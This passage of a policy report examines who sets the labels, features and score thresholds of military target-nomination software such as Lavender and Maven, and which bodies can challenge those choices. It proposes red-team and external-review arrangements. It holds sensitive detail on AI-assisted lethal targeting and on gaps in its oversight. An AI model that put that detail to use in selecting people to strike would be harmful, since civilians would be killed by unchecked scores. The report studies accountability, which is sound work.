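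The software also changed during operations. In his 2023 lecture, Colonel Yoav, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, said the unit had updated and upgraded its system about 150 times during the 2021 operation in Gaza, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The operation lasted 11 days, so that is about 14 updates a day. He did not say what they were. Some may have fixed faults or added fresh intelligence, while others could have changed whom the system picked out. At that pace, formal approval for each one seems unlikely, unless the unit had agreed in advance which kinds of change needed a senior officer's sign-off.

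Yoav was more direct about the threshold, saying in the same lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Abraham added the words "at which to attack a target" in square brackets when he quoted this in his article. Yoav may instead have meant the score at which a name reached an analyst for further work.

Human Rights Watch concludes from press reports that Israeli officers are responsible for setting the threshold for marking someone as a target. This is consistent with the lecture, because Yoav was both an officer and the head of a technical unit. "Officers" could mean military data scientists, targeting officers who need more names, or generals, and each group would have different information and different reasons for changing the threshold.

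### The approval of Lavender's lists

According to Abraham's sources, officers used Lavender's lists only as an aid until about two weeks into the war, when the army approved sweeping use of them after the sample check that put Lavender's accuracy at 90 percent. This is the choice that looks most like a formal decision, but the sources do not name the person who gave the approval or describe any document recording it.

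The army approved a change in how officers used the scores, which made every earlier choice about the model more important. Once analysts no longer have to investigate each name from scratch, a loosely defined label helps decide who is attacked, even if nobody has changed the code.

The Washington Post's sources describe the change somewhat differently. Two of them said analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that this dropped to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming the predictions at all. Another person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said that "sometimes they cut all the work". Vetting took between three minutes and five hours, compared with the 20 seconds B. described. Practice probably varied between units and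 from week to week, so one officer's account can't be taken to describe the whole army. The IDF says its rules require an independent examination of every target.

Some large choices apparently did not need approval from superiors. One of Abraham's sources said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to the system that tracked when targets went home. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

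The table combines the military's published procedure with what these officers and former officials said. "Unknown" means that no name or office is public.

| Parameter | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who can change it during operations | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of a target | Intelligence Directorate | Intelligence Directorate | The directorate, by amending its procedure | All intelligence officers |
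| Training labels | Analysts, then the data science team | Unknown | Unknown | People working with that team |
| Features | Probably Unit 8200's engineers | Unknown | Probably the same engineers | Analysts could look up the information behind a prediction |
| Threshold | Unit 8200, according to its AI chief | Unknown | Officers short of targets, according to B. | Officers using the lists |
| Acceptable error rate | Staff who checked the sample | "The army", with no name given | Unknown | At least some officers using the lists |
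| Human sources needed per name | Unknown | Unknown | Some soldiers skipped the requirement | Analysts |
| Names sent for home tracking | Individual officers | Nobody more senior, in one case | The same officers | Unknown |

The legal definition is the only parameter whose approver is publicly known. A classified file may well name who approved the others. Until someone releases it, an outsider cannot tell whether a senior officer accepted Lavender's labels and threshold or never saw them.

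### Who is responsible for Maven's models?

Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. Google was the project's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. Shabibi says several defence contractors trained the vision models jointly, and that the Pentagon initially led the effort. Demarest (2022) reports in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that the Pentagon was dividing up the project by October 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, later administered and oversaw Maven Smart System.

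On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that moved this work again. DefenseScoop reports that administration and oversight were to pass from the NGA to a programme office under the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The Pentagon's research and engineering office was to replace the NGA as "authorizing official". Such an official normally decides whether a system is secure enough to run on military networks, not whether a detector marks too many civilian trucks. The Army was to manage all the contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, oversight was to be transferred within 30 days, and Maven was to become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by September 30.

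Feinberg also wrote that formal status would allow rigorous testing standards and create clear lines of accountability for performance (Bloomberg, 2026). The war against Iran was then nine days old, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) notes that every US regional command was already using the platform. The memo presents clear accountability as something still to come, though it doesn't prove that earlier testing was poor.

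The public record shows which offices administer the system, pay for it and clear it for use. The Pentagon has apparently not said who tests a new vision model before it reaches a command, who tunes it afterwards, or who sets the minimum confidence score for a detection to appear on the screen. There may be several minimums. Suppose a contractor delivers a detector that discards anything below 50 percent, the programme office sets the platform to hide anything below 60, and an analyst lowers her own filter to 30. She would think she was seeing every detection above 30 percent, but the platform would still be hiding everything below 60. A red team that interviewed only the analyst would record the wrong threshold.

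Split responsibility also makes it harder to say who should have caught a mistake. Palantir may be right that it was not responsible for the outdated record of the Minab school. But if one office maintains the data, another runs the platform and a contractor supplies the models, each can do its job properly while nobody checks whether an old record should still produce a recommendation.

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover nomination software?

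The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including crewed and remotely operated armed platforms. The original 2012 version, as quoted by FAS, a Washington research group, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

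Software that only nominates targets does not meet that definition, because it doesn't fire and a person is supposed to choose from its suggestions. The directive's wider category of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapons that find possible targets and point them out to an operator, who decides which to engage. An armed drone with a built-in detector would be in this category.

It is much less clear that the current directive covers a separate platform such as Maven Smart System, which gathers detections from many sensors. Staff then assign an aircraft or missile that has its own controls. The argument for including the platform is that a user can go from detection to ordering a strike on one screen. However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating this software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition. If so, the current directive does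 not clearly cover the platform, and it even less clearly covers a program that only produces a list of names.

Coverage by the directive might make little practical difference. The directive's most demanding step is a review by senior officials, which semi-autonomous weapons do not normally need. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also cited a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet needed the review, although later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop (2026) found that the department would say little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

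A model that nominates targets must still comply with the law of war and the Pentagon's AI guidelines, but Eisner's report shows that some projects follow the guidelines loosely.

### What changed in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

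Under this policy, a supplier that accepts the new terms can no longer forbid target nomination by contract if the Pentagon considers it lawful. The supplier still trains the model, so it still influences which people or objects the model ranks highly. The military gains authority over how it uses the model but does not necessarily learn more about how the supplier built it.

The second change is still under way. On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened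 testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The 90 days ended on September 3, apparently without a public release of the new text. The revision could bring nomination software under the directive, as the CSIS argument would favour, or it could loosen the rules while leaving such software outside them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the definitions need an update but not wholesale replacement. Until the new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide.

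### The British approach

The UK's main directive on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, from office software to weapons, and from design to retirement. It would therefore cover a program that scores people but never fires anything, whether or not that program counts as a weapon.

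It also requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. A British red team would therefore have a named person to approach, unlike outsiders studying Lavender. But that officer oversees a whole organisation's AI and is unlikely to choose a model's labels or threshold personally, so the red team would still need to trace each choice to the people who made it.

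### Should commanders or engineers choose?

There is a good case for having the commander set the threshold. The right threshold depends on how much a correct strike is worth and how bad a wrong one would be, and a data scientist has no special knowledge of either. The commander also knows what else is happening in the operation and is legally answerable for the attack. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF says that commanders assess proportionality using all the information available to them.

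That information may not include the fact that there was a score. Former senior officials told The Washington Post that an analyst could click through to see what a prediction was based on, but that senior commanders who received daily reports on potential targets were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. One of the officials doubted that even the person writing the report knew. A commander who doesn't know that a name came from a model cannot have chosen the model's threshold. These reports went to the top of the army, though, and an officer in a target room could have known more. B., for example, knew that he was using Lavender.

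A threshold can also determine which cases a commander sees. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated how many people were still in a district by counting the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. A green light meant that the result was 25 percent or less and the unit could pass the building to a commander.

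Suppose 4,000 people normally live in a district and the software estimates that 900 remain. That is 22.5 percent, below the 25 percent limit, so the light is green. If the software has missed 300 people, such as children without phones and adults with flat batteries, the true figure is 30 percent and the light should not be green. The commander would still make the final decision, but somebody else would have chosen the limit and the way of counting people, and he would need to know about both to judge the risk properly.

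This supports the opposing view, that technical staff in effect make these decisions because commanders see only a list. That view applies best to the labels and features. Human Rights Watch adds that even developers do not write all of a model's assumptions, since the algorithm derives some from its training data. The organization still holds the owners, developers and users responsible.

The view fits the Israeli threshold less well. B. said the threshold came down because people were demanding more targets, which is an operational reason. The army also decided to target every rank of Hamas's military wing and to approve sweeping use of Lavender's lists, and engineers could not have ordered either. On this evidence, technical staff largely determined what a score meant, while officers in the targeting operation set the threshold, at least on some days. An officer who insisted on a score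 of 90 could believe he was being strict without knowing that the training data included rescue workers.

Giving commanders full control of the threshold would not solve this, because they are also the people under pressure to produce strikes. It would be safer for a commander to set the threshold before an operation and change it later only after technical staff have told him what the change would do and he has given a written reason. With the invented list used earlier, staff could tell him that the first reduction would add about 1,610 civilians, though he might still approve it.

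A red team can find out who actually sets the threshold by asking the commander, without warning, what score puts a person on the list, who last changed that threshold, and how many of the names near it are wrong. If the commander doesn't know, someone else is setting it. The team should also pick ten past nominations at random and ask the unit to reproduce each score with the software version used at the time. A unit that updates its system 14 times a day can do this only if it saves every version, and it should record who approved each change.

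## Can anyone independent contest these choices?

A red team can ask a commander who set his threshold, but he can decline to answer. If he also writes the team leader's annual review, the team leader may not ask twice. An independent challenger can press the question anyway, and four tests help to identify one:

1. Access: can the challenger see the model, the training labels and the records of past mistakes?
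2. Timing: does the challenger get involved before the army uses the model?
3. Power: can the challenger delay or change a setting, or only object to it?
4. Protection: can the challenger report a bad result without losing a job, a contract or a budget?

A reviewer who fails one of the four tests can be ineffective even after passing the other three. An auditor who sees everything a year after a campaign cannot help people the army has already attacked. An officer with full access and a veto may never use the veto if doing so would end his career.

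The table gives rough ratings based on the public record. Classified reviews may exist, so "no" in the last column means only that no review is publicly known.

| Challenger | Access | Timing | Power | Protection | Has examined a targeting model's parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | Case files, rarely the model | Before use | Advice, sometimes a veto | Weak | No |
| US operational test office | Good for programmes on its list | Before full production | Some, over major programmes | Partial | No |
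| US inspectors general | Good | Usually afterwards | None | Weak | No |
| US civilian-protection staff | Partial | Before strikes | Advice | Weak | No |
| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Probably good | Before use, in principle | None | Partial | No |
| Legislatures | Partial, through briefings and auditors | Usually afterwards | Strong | Strong | No |
| Courts | Only if secrecy claims fail | Afterwards | Strong | Strong | No |
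| UN inquiries | None without consent | Afterwards | None | Partial | No |
| Suppliers | Their own models | Before use | Can refuse or withdraw | Weak | No |
| Journalists | Leaks and sources | Afterwards | None | Weak for sources | Yes, SKYNET and Lavender |

### Lawyers and the devil's advocate

The First Additional Protocol requires its member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal to use. The United States, though not a member, also requires legal reviews of new weapons. A reviewer who finds a weapon unlawful can stop it before anyone uses it, which most other challengers cannot do.

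But a program that produces a list of names may not count as a weapon or a method of warfare. Even if it does, Lavender might pass a weapons review. The main test is whether armed forces could lawfully use something in its expected role, and they could lawfully use a scoring tool to decide whose file an analyst reads first. The result might change if someone lowered the threshold or analysts stopped reading the files, but neither change would necessarily prompt a new review. Armed forces rarely publish these reviews, and no public one appears to cover a system that scores people.

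Lawyers who advise on individual strikes see the case file, which may not show how a model produced the name. They can still prevent a bad strike, as Cox recalled doing. But in February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks. A junior lawyer would probably keep that in mind when deciding whether to challenge a popular targeting tool.

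After failing to foresee the attack of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a small review department, often called the devil's advocate unit. Its staff argue against the prevailing assessment and can send their papers directly to senior leaders. Israeli media have reported that the head of the unit warned of a possible Hamas attack in the weeks before October 7, 2023, and that his superiors did not act on the warning. If so, he had access to senior leaders and gave the warning in time, but he had no power to make anyone respond.

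The unit usually examines what an enemy will do next, and no public account describes it questioning Lavender's labels or threshold. Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, quotes Israeli personnel saying "there was no supervising mechanism in place to detect the mistake" when the system marked a civilian.

### The Pentagon's internal checks since 2025

The Pentagon's civilian harm programme was well placed to question a model's features. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the programme's 2022 strategy called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations and closer analysis of risks before an attack. Staff with that information could have checked whether a feature such as a change of address was picking out displaced families. But they could only advise commanders, and nothing public suggests that they ever examined a targeting model.

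The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the law requires the Pentagon to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, so the administration could not close it completely without Congress's agreement. This requirement did not protect the centre's work. According to Rose (2026), in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*, lawmakers accused Hegseth of defunding and impeding civilian protection, possibly illegally. Turse reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database. If the database included past cases of mistaken identity, a red team has lost some of the best available examples of civilians who look like targets.

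The Pentagon's operational test office has a stronger legal position. Congress created it in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon programme normally cannot enter full production until the office has reported on its tests. This gives the office some power to delay a missile, but software that engineers retrain every week may have no comparable point at which the office can delay it.

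On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

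| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

A letter from lawmakers, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit but gives the starting number of posts as 126. By GAO's count, the office went from about three programmes per post to just under four, and would have had nearly six if it had kept the old list. GAO's table gives the number of programmes but not their names, so it does not show whether Maven Smart System is one of the 173.

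Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on extra programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months and had fewer secure rooms. These losses would matter a lot in a review of a targeting model, because its training data is almost certainly classified. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

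Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside US departments and can demand internal records. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) evaluated how the Pentagon governs and acquires AI, but no public review by the office appears to test a targeting model's labels or threshold. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials. Their successors have the same powers, but they know the law did little to protect their predecessors.

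The Pentagon also has an office for responsible AI, but it sits within the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO), which promotes AI across the department. The CDAO's website describes its approach as "taking calculated risks" and "shattering bureaucratic inertia". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says the Chief Digital and AI Officer stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025 and now reports to the research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* says the earlier arrangement was meant to produce an "empowered" office.

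Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten responsible-AI posts by February 2026. Its officials told GAO that the council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staffing problem.

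### Congress and its auditors

GAO is well protected because its head serves a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. For the October report, it asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements matching the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the results (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). The projects included automatic target recognition. But GAO asked people about their projects and did not sample nominations to count the mistakes.

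GAO also cannot make the Pentagon follow its advice. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, and Senator Warren's office says the Pentagon had addressed none of them by August 2026.

Congress can contest these choices by writing a standard into law or refusing to fund a system. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares AI bills that several senators proposed in May and June 2026. Most call for testing but do not specify what to test, what standard to use or who should do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's bill is more specific and requires tests in operational environments with realistic numbers of civilians present.

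Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, the system made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. Early Maven software would have failed such a test. It correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Slotkin's condition does not cover software that only nominates targets. If Congress extended the condition to such software, it would also need to limit the total number of mistakes, because a longer list of targets could contain more mistakes even at the same error rate.

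The House version of the annual defence bill comes closer to addressing the parameters themselves. It would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including target development. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change". The Senate version would require a repository of AI failures and reviews of the risk to "nontargets". The two chambers have to agree on a joint text, so some of these provisions may disappear. According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the effect on civilians before the military starts using a system.

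Congress has held public hearings, but they have not put a model's settings on the record. Five outside experts, including one from Human Rights Watch and one from Amnesty International, testified at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on September 16, 2026, but nobody from the Pentagon did. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that having a person approve AI-enabled decisions might not be enough to keep people in control. The commission is a bipartisan House body with no power to pass or amend bills. Other lawmakers can get officials to attend, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer testified at a separate hearing on military innovation, transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about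 AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

### Courts, UN inquiries, suppliers and journalists

A court can order a government to disclose records or stop a practice, but someone first has to show that the practice affected them. Zaidan's claim failed because he could not show this. His co-plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria. In 2018 the judge allowed his claim to go ahead because a US citizen has a right to due process. The following year the government invoked the state secrets privilege, and the judge dismissed the case. An appeals court later ended it on the different ground that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes. No court examined how a model had scored either man.

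Israel's High Court came closer to a useful rule in its 2006 decision on targeted killings. It required an independent investigation after each such attack on a civilian, covering how precisely the army had identified the target. If investigators recorded the model's score and the reasons for it, a series of these investigations would test the model, though only after people had been attacked.

Court cases can also reveal information by accident. In June 2026, in a lawsuit against the AI company xAI, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that xAI's Grok model had contributed to work in Maven Smart System during the Iran war. The part of the sworn statement that Just Security quoted mentions 2,000 targets in 96 hours but gives no error rate.

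UN investigators depend on governments for access. The mission that examined the Minab strike could reach a finding about the missiles, but it could not make the United States hand over its target database. Israel has refused to cooperate with the UN's commission of inquiry on the Palestinian territories. UN status also gives experts limited protection. In July 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories.

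A supplier can examine its model before delivering it to the military, but may never see the labels and thresholds added later. It may also lose the contract if it objects to how the military uses the model. In a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, a competitor. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats freedom from suppliers' usage restrictions as part of responsible AI.

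In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Journalists had reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. A supplier can therefore withdraw a service without knowing a model's threshold. But withdrawal does not correct the threshold, and the customer can move to another company.

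Journalists are the only challengers in the table who have made a targeting model's parameters public, through the leaked SKYNET slides and Abraham's reporting on Lavender. In both cases, the system was already in use when the information came out, and the people who provided it took considerable risks.

Outside researchers have occasionally found relevant data. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch discovered that the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website contained what looked like operational data for 620 blocks of Gaza, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the military used these figures. If the military used them to estimate civilian harm, an outsider had found an outdated parameter that the military could have corrected. Human Rights Watch told Israel's privacy authority that the data had been published.

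Investigators can also identify the dead. The Independent and Airwars named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian killed in strikes in which the military acknowledged using AI, according to a story carried by Newswav. Identifying him gives an auditor a specific case to trace, but it does not show whether a model made a mistake.

### The case for keeping outsiders out

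Armed forces have good reasons to keep a model's features secret. If fighters learned that changing phones every few months raised their scores, they would keep the same phone. Each person given access could also leak the information. Security clearances do not fully prevent leaks, since Snowden had a clearance when he copied the SKYNET slides.

A small cleared team would keep that risk low, and it could publish an error rate without naming any of the model's features. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members can read classified files, did something similar in 2014. It reported that it had found no case of a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Some findings would still have to stay secret. If the public learned that displaced people accounted for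 most of a model's mistakes, fighters could infer that the model was tracking movement. The reviewers could give that detail to the army and a legislative committee and publish only the overall error rate.

Speed is a serious objection to reviewing each strike, because an outsider who spent a day on each name would make the system useless. Retired general David Deptula argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that civilian-harm procedures built for counter-insurgency would probably not work in a war with a country such as China. But reviewers who check labels and thresholds instead of individual names can do most of their work before a campaign begins.

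Reviewers could also approve a range of settings in advance. If they tested thresholds from 90 to 98 and recorded the error rate at each, a commander could move within that range at any hour but would need the reviewers' agreement to go down to 85. Under British surveillance law, a judicial commissioner must normally approve an interception warrant before it takes effect, but in an urgent case a minister can issue it at once and the commissioner reviews it within three working days. A similar emergency rule for a threshold that puts people on a strike list would need a much shorter review period, because a commissioner can order intercepted material destroyed, but no reviewer can reverse a strike.

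Commanders may object that they are responsible for winning the battle and legally responsible for the attack, so an outside reviewer should not control their tools. The reviewer may also be too cautious, since people would blame him if a bad setting led to a civilian's death but probably not if a fighter left off the list killed a soldier. These are reasons to let the reviewer impose only a short delay. A named senior official could override the delay in writing, and the commander could still attack targets that analysts had identified without the model.

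The argument from command responsibility also assumes that the commander's own staff provide a check. Clark points out that conventional planning has checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a decision. When software replaces some of those planners, an outside reviewer partly restores the check they provided. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agrees that using AI in target planning needs legislative oversight, but warns that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities and that lawmakers may be slow to loosen them as the technology improves (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

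### What could wrongly scored people be offered?

A person refused a loan can ask the bank why, but a man with a score of 91 on a target list does not know that the list exists. He therefore can't appeal before an attack, and an appeal afterwards is useless. If the army told him about the list, it would also be warning every real fighter on it.

One substitute is an advocate for groups of civilians. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent a person's interests in secret hearings and usually cannot speak to the person after seeing the evidence. A similar lawyer could represent Gaza's ambulance crews without knowing any of them by name. She would ask what share of the crews the model flags and why, and argue for removing any feature that led it to flag people for doing emergency work. She would need access to the model and the right to be heard before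 the army used it.

An army could also accept requests for correction without revealing who is on the list. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, tells unsuccessful complainants only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they do not learn whether anyone was watching them. A journalist like Zaidan could ask a cleared reviewer to check his file and receive the same reply as everyone else, whether or not the reviewer had corrected an error. But few people would give their phone number and address to an army that was bombing their city. Aid organisations already share their movements with armed forces, and this does not always protect them. In April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen workers whose convoy had coordinated its route with the military.

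The army can do more without waiting for a request. It could make every nomination expire after a fixed period, so that a man does not stay on the list because of a phone he no longer owns. It could also require an analyst to look for evidence that the person is a civilian and record the results.

After a strike, the family could receive an explanation, an acknowledgement and compensation. The Pentagon has acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). A family cannot learn from an annual total why the military chose their house. If investigators found that a score had contributed to that choice, they could give the case to the people who maintain the model, who should correct the dead man's label and look for other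 people flagged for the same reasons.

### Where to put the red team

An army that wanted a permanent red team could place it inside the unit that develops the model, elsewhere in the defence ministry, or in a cleared external body created by law:

| Test | Inside the developing unit | Elsewhere in the ministry | Cleared external body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good: works with the live system | Fair: depends on other offices sharing data | Fair: needs a legal right to the data and time to learn the system |
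| Timing | Good: can test every update | Fair: can test before first use and after major changes | Poor, unless the law requires the army to notify it |
| Power | Fair: can fix a setting within hours if the unit's commander agrees | Good, if the minister lets it suspend a model | Fair: can delay a setting only if the law says so |
| Protection | Poor: the unit's commander controls careers | Fair: the minister controls the budget | Good: can have fixed terms and its own budget |

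Only a team inside the unit is likely to keep up with 14 software updates a day, but that team is also the easiest to silence. A team elsewhere in the ministry would be safe from the unit's commander but not from the minister, as the test office's experience in 2025 showed. An external body would be safer, though creating it by law does not guarantee that it can keep working. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum.

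The army could combine an inside team with an external body. The inside team would run the tests and fix ordinary faults. The external body would approve the definition of a target and the range of thresholds, and would recheck some of the inside team's work without seeing its answers. The recheck could be small. If the inside team was wrong about one in ten of the names it had confirmed as fighters, external reviewers who correctly judged a random sample of 30 of those names would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.
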